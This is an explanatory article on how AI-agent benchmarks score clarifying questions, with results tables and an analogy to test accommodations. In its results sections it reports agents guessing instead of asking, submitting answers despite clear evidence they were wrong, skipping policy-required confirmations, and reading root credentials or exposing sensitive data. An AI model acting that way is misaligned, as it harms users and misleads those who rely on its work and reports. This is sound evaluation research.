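# Scoring AI agents that ask clarifying questions during benchmark tasks

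## What happens when an agent asks a question during a benchmark task?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands, searching a mailbox or booking a flight. Researchers and developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Sometimes an agent stops mid-task to ask what the user wants. Usually no person is there to reply, so the question's effect on the score depends on how the evaluator (whoever defines or runs the test) has set it up to handle questions.

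A task consists of an instruction, a starting environment and a criterion for success. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions and tools and runs a loop in which the model proposes a step and the harness executes it and returns the result. When the loop ends, an automatic scorer, or grader, marks the run. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Graders that check outcomes in this way inspect files and records at the end of a run, and even a sensible question to the user changes neither.

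### Gaps in the instructions

An agent has good reason to ask a question when a task is underspecified, meaning that the instructions omit something the agent needs, state it ambiguously or contradict themselves about it. *LHAW*, by Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), uses "Book a reasonable flight" as an example of missing information, because the user gives no budget. *AppWorld-UL*, by Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), includes an ambiguous request in which a user wants to return the shirt bought last week, but the order history shows several shirts. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), gives an example of a contradiction, in which a request for statistics on northern California schools goes on to name southern Californian ones. A task is complete when the instructions and the environment together contain everything the agent needs.

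Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for missing information and treat ambiguity separately, while *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for both. The wider sense suits scoring better because in both cases the agent must choose between asking and proceeding on a guess.

Agents discover many gaps only after they start work. Trinh and colleagues tested this on database tasks by removing the tools that let Claude Opus 4.6 inspect the database, leaving it only the task description and a way to ask questions. The share of gaps it resolved by asking fell from 61% to 11%. Clarifying questions, which are requests to the user for information or permission that bears on the task, therefore tend to come mid-run.

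Pu and colleagues list the instruction "Send the report to the team" as one example. Suppose an agent receives it, opens the company directory and finds two teams, finance and sales, either of which might want the report. The user means finance. The agent asks, "Which team?"

### Nobody can answer

In the simplest setup there is no user, and the harness determines what happens after a question. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a standard agent loop that runs until the model calls a "submit" tool. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a model that writes a message without calling any tool gets an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its "best judgement". The reply is meant for models that forget to call a tool, but a question such as "Which team?" would also trigger it. If a test builder turns off the submit tool, the run by default ends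 as soon as the model stops calling tools, so asking a question in plain text ends the run.

OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness*, the guide to an open-source framework for coding agents, gives a blunter example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents must fix real reported bugs. Whenever the agent sends a message instead of a command, it gets a canned reply telling it to continue with whatever approach it finds suitable and, in capitals, never to ask for human help. After repeated messages, the reply adds that the agent may give up. According to the guide, an agent that got no reply could wait forever for input.

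Huang and colleagues left agents' questions unanswered. They ran 20 combinations of model and harness on 48 tasks, each in one complete and six underspecified versions, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. The grader scored the work as it stood at the end of the run. The researchers acknowledge that waiting for a necessary answer can be appropriate, but the task still counts as incomplete. Under this rule, the agent with the two teams fails because it never sent the report.

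### A simulated user can answer

Other evaluators add a question channel, which lets the agent ask questions during the test and get replies. It is usually a tool connected to a simulated user, a program that answers in place of a person. Pu and colleagues built theirs from a language model that has the complete original task and the facts they removed from it. It answers questions about those facts and leaves everything else to the agent's judgement. The tool in the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues is stricter. If the agent asks about a registered gap, the tool returns the missing fact, and it answers any other question with "irrelevant question".

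*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) uses the same method in long office-style tasks, which would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim from messy receipts, e-mails and bank records, and runs into an inconsistency that only the user can clear up. The grader then compares the final state with a list of checkpoints, on average 27 per task.

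If the agent can put questions to a simulated user, it asks "Which team?", is told "finance", sends the report and passes. An agent that picked finance without asking also passes, so the task result doesn't show whether the agent asked. Pu and colleagues report the number of questions alongside the success rate instead of subtracting it. This all assumes that the simulated user answers as a real one would, which is a separate problem.

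### The task is a conversation

*τ-BENCH* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 115 retail and 50 airline customer service tasks, in which they have to find out what the customer wants. The agent gets tools to read and write a database of orders or reservations, and a policy document with rules such as that customers cannot change basic economy tickets. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction hidden from the agent that sets out who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for.

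In one task, a simulated customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent looks up the booking and finds a basic economy fare, which the policy does not let it change. Because the booking is less than 24 hours old and can still be cancelled, the agent asks whether to cancel it and book a new flight. The conversation continues until the customer ends it. A program then checks whether the final database is identical to the one correct end state and whether the agent's messages contained the facts the customer needed. The run scores 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise.

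For that to work, each task must have only one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' hidden instructions until they saw no ambiguity, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find the faulty ones. The agent may start with a vague request, but the customer always has the missing information.

This scheme doesn't count questions. If the two-teams case were such a task, "finance" would appear only in the hidden instruction, and the agent would ordinarily learn it by asking. The question is necessary only as a practical way to get that information. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can process a return without the confirmation the policy requires and still receive full marks, since the database looks the same either way.

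### Asking, or reporting a dead end, is the expected result

Chen and colleagues closed that loophole with a main measure that checks the final state, as usual, but also requires the agent to have asked every necessary question. They built 516 tasks by taking complete tasks from a simulated world of nine everyday apps, removing a fact or changing the surroundings, and giving the missing piece to a simulated user. The tasks call for a clarifying question, a report that the request cannot be met, an approval before a costly step, or some mixture of these. One task is nearly the two-teams case. The user wants a workout note attached to an e-mail, and the notes app holds two, "workout plan" and "workout motivation". An agent that happens to attach the right one without asking fails.

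A test doesn't have to reply to the agent's question. *When2Call* (2025), a set of multiple-choice items about tool use, asks the model to choose among a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and "unable to answer".

When no answer could make a task possible, the agent should say so. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 such tasks. They collected successful runs by several models and removed the tools that all of those runs had used. A payment task, for example, lost its payment tool. Human checkers confirmed that over 94% of a sample were truly impossible. The correct response to these tasks is a stop signal, and carrying on counts as an error. Because an agent that always gave up would get every impossible task right, agents are also tested on the original, solvable tasks, where they get no credit for stopping. OSWorld, the predecessor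 of the long office-style benchmark, also mixes solvable and impossible tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed it, counts about 8% of its 361 tasks as impossible by design.

### Penalise, permit, reward

These arrangements reflect three policies. Evaluators can penalise questions by lowering the result, permit them without changing the score, or reward them by making credit depend on the agent having asked when it was necessary. A benchmark can apply different policies to different types of question. Chen and colleagues reward necessary questions and permit the rest, to which the simulated user replies with something like "Please decide it yourself". They chose not to deduct for extra questions because a deduction could penalise reasonable ones that they had not foreseen. Trinh and colleagues also reward necessary questions but lower one of the agent's scores for irrelevant ones.

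That deduction is an explicit penalty, since a rule specifies the fault and how much to deduct for it. The first arrangement has an implicit penalty. No rule mentions questions, but an agent that asks one leaves the work unfinished, and the grader scores it as unfinished. This penalty applies to necessary and unnecessary questions alike, and an evaluator may not know it exists.

Leaving an agent's questions unanswered can lower its score substantially. When Huang and colleagues withheld the goal of a task, agents completed 13.8% of runs, compared with 77.0% when the instructions were complete. The researchers then estimated how the agents might have done if their questions had been answered. They replaced each run in which an agent had asked a question with the same system's average on the complete version, which raised completion to 38.0%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that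 one reply restores everything the agent lacked, but even a fraction of the 24-point gain would reorder many leaderboards. Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with one model, GPT-5.5. It completed 78.1% of their tasks when its prompt included all the missing facts and 12.8% when a simulated user refused to tell it anything.

### Why the scoring is disputed

The table shows how the two-teams task comes out if the agent makes correct use of any answer it gets.

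| Arrangement | Asks "Which team?" | Guesses finance | Guesses sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can answer | Fails, unless it then guesses right | Passes | Fails |
| A simulated user can answer | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The task is a conversation | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Asking is the expected result | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Only the last row distinguishes a well-founded answer from a lucky one. In the first row, an agent that flips a coin passes half the time, while an agent that asks and waits never passes. Trinh and colleagues object to this, arguing that the common benchmarks reward "confident autonomy" and that high scores then encourage companies to deploy agents whose habit of guessing nobody has tested. To limit lucky passes, they admit a task only if models without the question channel pass it at most 5% of the time, which would exclude the two-teams task.

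Repeated runs reveal only some kinds of guessing. Yao and colleagues report how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task. An agent that guesses at random between two options would succeed in all three of three attempts only one time in eight. But a model that always picks the first team in the directory will be right every time or wrong every time, so repeated runs can't show that it is guessing.

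But questions also burden the user. Pu and colleagues note that a question interrupts a person and holds up the work until they reply, and that too many questions wear down the user's trust. Trinh and colleagues criticize guessing, but they also remark that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. A benchmark that gave credit for every question would push developers towards building that kind of agent.

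Another view is that the task should not omit information the agent needs. Anthropic advises evaluators to state everything the grader checks. It cites tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that told the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, although the grader checked one particular location. On this view, better instructions would solve the problem, and how questions are scored would hardly matter. Anthropic's advice is sound for a test of technical skill, but hard to follow completely. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task that tells the agent to "align" the first textbox on several slides, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. One of the two reviewers found the instruction fatally ambiguous, and the other guessed which meaning the answer key required.

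## Do current agents ask when they need to?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents asked clarifying questions too rarely. When a task lacked facts that only the user could supply, most agents obtained fewer than half of those facts, even with a simulated user ready to answer.

Two measures recur in these experiments. Question recall is the share of necessary missing facts that an agent obtained by asking. Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that were necessary, though benchmarks differ in how they count this. An agent that never asks has a recall of zero, while one that asks about everything has high recall and low precision.

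### Phone tasks with a user ready to answer

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps. The phone belongs to an invented user called Jordan Avery, and each agent starts with a log of 3,051 things Avery has done on it. Every task leaves out some details. The agent can infer some of them from the log but must message a simulated user to learn the rest, and that user answers only what the agent asks.

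If Avery says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", a good agent finds the restaurant in past bookings and asks for the time and number of guests, which aren't in the log. The designers labelled every missing detail as something the agent could look up or something it had to ask about, so they could count both needless questions and failures to ask.

A task counts as a success only if the agent gets every operation and detail right. Precision here is the share of requests that obtained a new fact the log did not contain.

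| Agent | Success (%) | Question recall (%) | Question precision (%) | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 44.2 | 65.8 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 23.9 | 77.1 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 15.9 | 75.0 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 10.6 | 70.6 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2 | 21.2 | 70.6 | 0.21 |

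Claude Opus 5 did best. It performed 91.6% of the required phone operations, such as making a restaurant booking, but had more trouble with choices. It made 76.3% of them correctly when it could infer the answer from the log, but only 51.3% when the answer had to come from the user. All seven agents did worse on the choices they needed to ask about.

Precision looks better than recall, but it is calculated from very few questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash sent about ten messages in the whole benchmark, so changing two or three of them could have changed its precision substantially. Recall is more reliable because the tasks contain more than a hundred facts that the agents needed to ask for.

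Some agents also made more correct choices than their questions would explain. Kimi K3 obtained 15.9% of the facts that only the user had, yet got 39.3% of the corresponding choices right. The two figures are averaged differently, but the gap suggests that many guesses were right, even though the designers tried to choose answers that differed from the apps' default settings.

### Tasks with several gaps

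Trinh and colleagues set a harder test of 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. Each task has three to five planted gaps, and missing one is enough to fail. The team started with tasks that the best models solved about 85% of the time with full information. Human experts then removed parts of that information, made them vague or contradicted them.

Every gap had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, fit the existing task, and matter enough that a wrong guess would spoil the result. It also needed a single exact answer that the agent could not find in its files, guess, or learn from the answer to another gap. An unstated limit of three retries would not qualify, because an experienced developer could guess it.

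The team then ran models on each task to decide whether to include it. Besides the 5% limit on passes without the question tool, the team required at least one model to pass nearly 90% of the time when the prompt included all the missing facts. This excluded tasks that were too difficult even with full information. So if a model passes when given the facts but fails when it has to ask for them, a lack of technical skill probably isn't the main reason it fails.

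In the results, a task counts as solved if the model solved it in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Task type | Solved with all information (%) | Solved with the question tool (%) | Question recall (%) | Question precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
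| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |

No model kept even half of the success rate it had with all the information. Part of the drop occurs because an agent has to find every gap, so even a moderate rate of asking leads to a low success rate. Claude Opus 4.6's recall on database tasks was 61%. If a task has four gaps and a model has an independent 61% chance of asking about each one, it closes all four in about 14% of attempts, and does so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. Claude's actual success rate was 39.3%.

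Newer models have since superseded all four, and Trinh and colleagues also give scores for two of the successors. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, against 1% for GPT-5.4, and its recall on them was twice as high, at 55%. But Claude Opus 4.7 had the same 35% recall on software tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 now have successors too, so the table is better evidence of how the difficulty arises than of how large it is today.

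Training can change how agents ask for help. A project summary of *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model to seek help more effectively raised its score on a combined measure of recall and precision by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved how the model asked on software tasks. The team tested on only 30 tasks of each type, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the untrained model's low recall was evidently not a fixed limit.

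### Missing goals and missing rules

In both of those tests, an agent that asked the right question got an answer. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, and their results depended heavily on the kind of information missing.

The six underspecified versions of each task cover three kinds of information: the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (which inputs and sources it should use), and the constraints (what it may and may not do, such as opening private files). For each kind, one version makes the information ambiguous and another leaves it out. Three runs of every version, with five models in four harnesses, made 20,160 runs in total.

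When the instructions were complete, agents finished the work in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. The underspecified versions gave these results:

| What was wrong with the instructions | Finished the work (%) | Kept to the constraints (%) | Did both (%) | Asked a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
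| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

In 80.0% of the runs with a missing goal, the agent broke no rule but left the work unfinished. Some of these agents stopped to ask a question, such as "Please specify the desired permission configuration and required final action." Many others stopped without asking. In a closer analysis of the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 55 of 112 such runs contained a question.

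When a constraint is missing, by contrast, the agent still has a goal and the tools to reach it, so nothing stops the work or prompts a question. Agents finished about as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness exposed sensitive data in 95.0% of runs with a missing constraint, compared with 0.7% of runs with complete instructions.

The 0% success rate needs careful reading because the grader enforced the original constraints even when nobody had told the agent about them. It is hard to blame an agent for opening a file it didn't know was off limits. The researchers had also added tools that gave access to forbidden material, and the descriptions of that material could change with the instructions. In a task about access logs, the complete version labels two items as private or secret, but in one harness the version with an ambiguous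 constraint describes them as aids to validation.

Still, some of the breaches look careless. In a task to create a storage bucket, GLM-5.3 read the account's root credentials in all three runs where a constraint was missing from the instructions, although it had finished the same task without the credentials when the instructions were complete. A cautious person might have checked before opening such a file, even without a rule against it. The result therefore mixes careless breaches with ones that an agent had no way to foresee.

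The harness also affects how often an agent asks, so a measured rate of asking reflects both the model and the harness. Averaged over the six underspecified versions, the same five models asked a question in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, and in between 8.5% and 10.7% of runs in the other three harnesses.

### Which gaps lead to a question

Agents are more likely to ask when something visibly blocks them. In runs by Huang and colleagues, agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues noticed a similar difference when they compared ways of removing information. Vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to a confident but wrong assumption, while deleting the detail may have made the gap easier to recognise. When Ning and colleagues made the user's preferred option unavailable in some tasks, agents sent 2.3 times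 as many messages.

Without such an obstacle, an agent may never treat the missing detail as something to decide. Ning and colleagues describe an agent that had to book a round trip without being told the dates and left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged. In other failed runs, the agent recognised that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. Qwen 3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning, then reasoned its way to a guess.

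Qwen 3.8-27B obtained a smaller share of the facts that only the user had when it was given more information about the user. It obtained 33.6% with no activity log and 21.2% with the full log. With the log, it asked fewer needless questions but also fewer necessary ones, perhaps because a long record of past behaviour let it make a plausible guess about almost anything.

Trinh and colleagues also found that an agent sometimes recognised a problem but didn't act on it. They examined 20 database runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had the question tool but pursued the wrong aim or made up information. In 8 of them (40%), it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Elfeki and colleagues put this share at 45%, but that matches the figure for 20 runs in which Claude had no question tool.

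Search agents can also keep searching instead of asking. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 211 multi-step search questions, mostly in Chinese, with an average of 2.2 planted ambiguities each. When the prompt gave no hint of ambiguity, the models asked for clarification between 0.07 and 0.84 times per question. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, reached the correct final answer 43.1% of the time. Agents that searched repeatedly instead of asking often did worse than agents that guessed straight away.

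These models were evidently much better at phrasing useful questions than at recognising when they needed to ask one. For ten of the eleven models, the researchers rated at least 87% of the clarifying questions as accurate. Qwen3.6-Max had the highest rating, at 94.7%, but asked least often and had the lowest success rate, 12.3%.

Earlier work on coding agents supports the same conclusion. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten 500 real bug reports that human reviewers had judged clear enough to work from. When the prompt required agents to question a simulated user, all six models fixed more bugs than they did with the shortened reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports. The models could therefore use the answers well, at least when they were required to ask.

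In a second experiment, the same researchers gave agents either a full or a shortened report and let them decide whether to ask questions. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any for 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly for 8% of the full ones. With the prompt that encouraged questions most strongly, those rates fell to 18% and 3%. But Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, and Llama 3.1 70B, when strongly encouraged, asked needlessly for 93% of the full reports.

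These models are now old, and the experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code first and asked later would appear to have missed the gap. But unlike tests in which every task contains a gap, the experiment included complete tasks, so it can measure how often an agent asks questions when the user has already said everything necessary.

### Asking about what matters

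More questions help only if they are about the right things. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. The agent receives a request and incomplete or outdated records, and a simulated operator holds the facts that have changed.

In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The first has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. The second has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the plan. The researchers used an optimisation program to determine which facts affect the plan, and paired many of these with similar facts that don't. An agent that reasons about its plan should uncover more of the facts that matter.

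The agents showed only a slight preference for asking about facts that mattered over lookalikes that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models, learned 52% of the facts that mattered and 41% of the lookalikes before it submitted its first plan. Gemini 3.8 Flash learned 39% and 32%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash learned 43% and 38%. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The preference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the lookalikes.

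The first plan was unworkable on 58% of tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol and on 79% to 98% for the other models. When the models received all the facts at the start, their first plans were unworkable on 5% to 28% of tasks.

This test is harder than the others because the records may show no sign that anything is missing. The agent has to work out which of many entries would change the plan if they were wrong, then ask about those entries by name. The operator does not answer general questions such as "any other constraints?", though a real dispatcher might. The results show that agents are poor at choosing specific questions, but probably understate what an agent could learn from a helpful colleague.

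Models also differ greatly in how often they ask. Pu and colleagues adapted their tasks from three existing benchmarks. On tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A language model reviewed the runs that included questions and found over-asking in 38% of GPT-5.2's, the highest share of any model, and under-asking in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

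GPT-5.2's persistent questioning did help on the coding tasks, however. Its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 79%. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 gained less per question than any of the other four models, so whether its approach was better there depends on how much the user minds being interrupted.

These habits do not carry over reliably between tests. The GPT models that Trinh and colleagues tested asked least, at 1.0 to 1.8 questions per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 per database task. Trinh and colleagues think these patterns are stable within model families because they appeared in both of their task types, but the contrast with the earlier results makes that doubtful. The two teams used different model versions, tools and tasks, any of which could have changed how often an agent asked.

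### How ordinary are planted gaps?

Researchers deliberately remove details that agents can't guess, so that agents can't pass by luck. Because the details are chosen this way, the resulting drop in success doesn't measure how agents would do on ordinary requests.

Pu and colleagues give some idea of how much the selection matters. Their software generated 233 versions of 13 office tasks with details removed, favouring details that seemed important and hard to guess. Agents failed every attempt at 146 versions and succeeded at least once at 69. The other 18 had become different tasks that made sense as written. So about 30% of the gaps did not reliably stop an agent that had nobody to ask, even though the software had picked them for their importance. The 5% limit that Trinh and colleagues set would exclude many gaps of this kind.

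Requiring a single exact answer also excludes a common kind of gap, where any sensible choice will do. A user who asks for a chart without naming a colour may have no preference, in which case asking would waste their time. An agent that has learned from such requests to fill in details by itself would do badly on planted gaps, though this habit would often be right outside the benchmark.

Artificial gaps can also differ from natural ones in their wording. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened bug reports with real reports that human reviewers had found underspecified. The real ones contained more code, error messages and file references, which help an agent work out what the user meant. The user's meaning was therefore harder to guess from the shortened reports. Those reports should also have been easier to recognise as incomplete, which makes it more striking that most models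 did not ask about them.

Trinh and colleagues argue that silent guessing is a major cause of failure in practice and link it to a reported failure rate of over 90% in companies' trials of agents. They cite CRMArena-Pro for that rate, but it is a benchmark of simulated business tasks, so it can't show how often guessing causes failures in real use.

None of these experiments measures how often deployed agents ask, or how often an ordinary request has a gap that would change the result. The harm from low recall depends heavily on how common such gaps are. Claude Opus 5 found 44% of them on the phone tasks. If every missed gap spoils the work, an agent with that recall would fail for this reason on about 3% of requests when one in twenty has a gap, and on 28% when half do.

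## Is asking part of the skill being tested? Lessons from test accommodations

An agent can lose marks for missing a gap in its instructions or for stopping to ask about one. Whether it should lose marks in either case depends on what the score is meant to show. Examination boards have faced a similar problem for decades, because a pupil who gets extra time or hears the questions read aloud may earn a score that doesn't mean the same as everyone else's. Educational researchers have a theory and an experimental design for studying this problem, and evaluators can apply both to agents.

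### What a score is supposed to show

Three American professional associations publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The opening chapter of the 2014 edition, *Validity*, uses "construct" for the characteristic a test should measure, such as mathematics achievement or anxiety. A test underrepresents its construct if it leaves out something important. For example, an anxiety test might record only bodily reactions and ignore thoughts and feelings. Scores can also depend on something outside the construct, as when pupils lose marks in mathematics because they read English poorly. Researchers call the resulting score differences construct-irrelevant variance.

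Agent benchmarks can reward irrelevant skills or leave out relevant ones. The Terminal-Bench tasks that didn't say where to save a script rewarded guessing, which has little to do with programming. Specifying the location fixes that problem. But if a company uses the resulting score to predict how the agent will handle hurried requests from its staff, the benchmark leaves out a large part of the job, which is noticing what the staff forgot to say.

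*Validity* rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" because evidence supports a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. For example, a mathematics test may place students in the right course and still be a bad way to evaluate their teachers.

Earlier theorists had divided validity into types. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that there is only one, construct validity, which draws on many kinds of evidence and covers both how people interpret scores and how they use them. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, also faulted the older view for neglecting the social consequences of using scores. By that reasoning, if a use of agent scores leads developers to build agents that guess instead of asking, that counts against the use. Shepard (2016) thinks Messick's matrix for presenting his theory was a mistake, because it led readers to separate things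 that belong together, but she too wants researchers to organise validation around particular uses.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this idea into a practical method. The evaluator writes out the chain of claims that leads from a performance to a decision, then looks for the weakest one. For a coding benchmark, the claims might be that the grader recognises a correct fix, that the chosen bugs resemble other bugs, that an agent able to fix them in the test would fix them for a customer, and that the customer should therefore buy the agent. If the harness never answers questions, the claim about the grader may still hold, but the claim that the agent would fix the same bugs for a customer is weaker, because a customer could have answered.

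*Validity* requires test developers to provide evidence for the uses they intend, and anyone who wants to use the scores differently to provide evidence for that use. Trinh and colleagues fear that companies will deploy agents that guess. If companies do so based on a benchmark whose makers claimed only to measure technical skill, the companies are therefore partly to blame.

### Accommodation or modification?

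AERA's briefing slides, *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, describe two kinds of change to a test under the 2014 Standards. An accommodation retains the original construct and gives scores comparable to those from the ordinary test, while a modification changes the construct, so the scores may not be comparable.

Reading a test aloud may or may not replace the skill being tested. A pupil who hears a mathematics problem still has to solve it. But in a test of decoding, the skill of turning printed letters into words, the person reading aloud does the decoding for the pupil.

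Lovett (2025), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, distinguishes target skills, which a test exists to measure, from access skills, which a person needs to take the test. In an exam on test theory, calculating a standard error is a target skill, while seeing the page and filling in circles with a pencil are access skills. Accommodations should make up for weak access skills but not for weak target skills.

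This works only if someone has said what the test is meant to measure. The reading test in NAEP, the US national survey of school achievement, officially measures comprehension, but the National Academies found no explicit statement in its framework that the designers counted decoding written words as part of comprehension. *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests* concludes that reading the test aloud probably changes what it measures, though extra time may be acceptable. Someone who thinks comprehension includes understanding a story read aloud could disagree, and the framework would not settle the matter. Similarly, in a benchmark of real bug reports, working out what the reporter meant could be part of fixing the bug or an obstacle to it.

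Even when the target skill is clear, it is often hard to tell which kind of change has been made. Lovett finds the distinction meaningful in theory, but notes that in practice nobody may know whether scores remain comparable, so he calls both kinds accommodations and treats comparability as an empirical question. *Fairness and Test Adaptations for Students With Functional Impairments* criticises classifying changes by whether they affect the testing occasion or the test itself, and proposes using evidence on reliability and validity instead. For agents, the criticised approach would class a question tool as a change to the occasion, because it alters the harness and leaves the task's text untouched, even though an over-generous simulated user could give away the solution through it.

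In 1994 S. E. Phillips proposed five questions to ask before granting an accommodation. In Lovett's updated version, the questions are whether the change would alter the test's statistical properties, whether it would interfere with the target skills, whether it would also help pupils without disabilities, whether the pupil could manage under standard conditions, and whether the procedure for deciding these points is reliable and valid.

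Most of these carry over to a question channel with little change. Whether a pupil could manage under standard conditions becomes whether the agent could have found the fact with its own tools. Whether the decision is reliable becomes whether reviewers agree about which tasks have gaps, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about the instruction to "align" a textbox. Educational researchers have spent years studying whether an accommodation helps those who don't need it.

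### Who gains from the help?

Researchers who study test accommodations usually start from the interaction hypothesis, that a valid accommodation raises the scores of the pupils who need it and leaves other pupils' scores unchanged. The name comes from statistics, where two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other. To test the hypothesis, researchers need four sets of results, from pupils with and without a disability, each tested with and without the accommodation.

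Sireci, Li and Scarpati, in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, looked for this pattern in 38 empirical studies. Of the 14 experimental entries they list for students with disabilities, six supported the hypothesis, two supported it in part and six did not. The table gives average gains from three experiments they describe, by Tindal, Weston, Meloy and their colleagues, and from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) by Chiu and Pearson. Gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread.

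| Help given | Study | Gain, pupils with disabilities | Gain, other pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test read aloud | Tindal | 0.76 | −0.20 |
| Mathematics test read aloud | Weston | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Tests in four subjects read aloud | Meloy | about 0.75 | about 0.50 |
| Extra time | Chiu and Pearson | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All accommodations | Chiu and Pearson | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Only Tindal's result fits the strict hypothesis. In Weston's study the other pupils gained too, but the review still counts the result as support because pupils with disabilities gained about twice as much. Fuchs and colleagues called this kind of additional gain a differential boost. Sireci and colleagues propose a similar revised hypothesis, that an accommodation should help the intended group more than it helps anyone else.

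Fuchs and colleagues tested several kinds of help in mathematics on 192 pupils with learning disabilities and 181 without. On most of the material, extra time and calculators helped the pupils with disabilities no more than the others, though accommodations did help them more on problem solving. In a reading experiment of similar size, extra time and large print helped both groups about equally. Only the pupils with learning disabilities did better when they read the passages aloud, but an adult tested pupils one at a time only in this condition, so the individual attention may account for part of the gain.

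In both experiments, teachers recommended accommodations for many more pupils than benefited from them. People are apparently poor at predicting who needs help, which is a reason to measure the effect rather than rely on an evaluator's sense that a task looks complete.

The evidence on extra time fits the strict hypothesis least well. Sireci and colleagues describe a review by Zuriff in which students with learning disabilities did better with extra time in 31 of 32 comparisons, but students without disabilities also improved in half of their comparisons. Many of those comparisons used a reading test with a tight time limit, on which almost anyone would do better with more time.

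If a test isn't meant to measure speed, the time limit is the problem, and everyone should get more time. Lovett similarly concludes that when help benefits people in general, test designers should either reconsider whether it affects the skills being tested or build it into the test for everyone.

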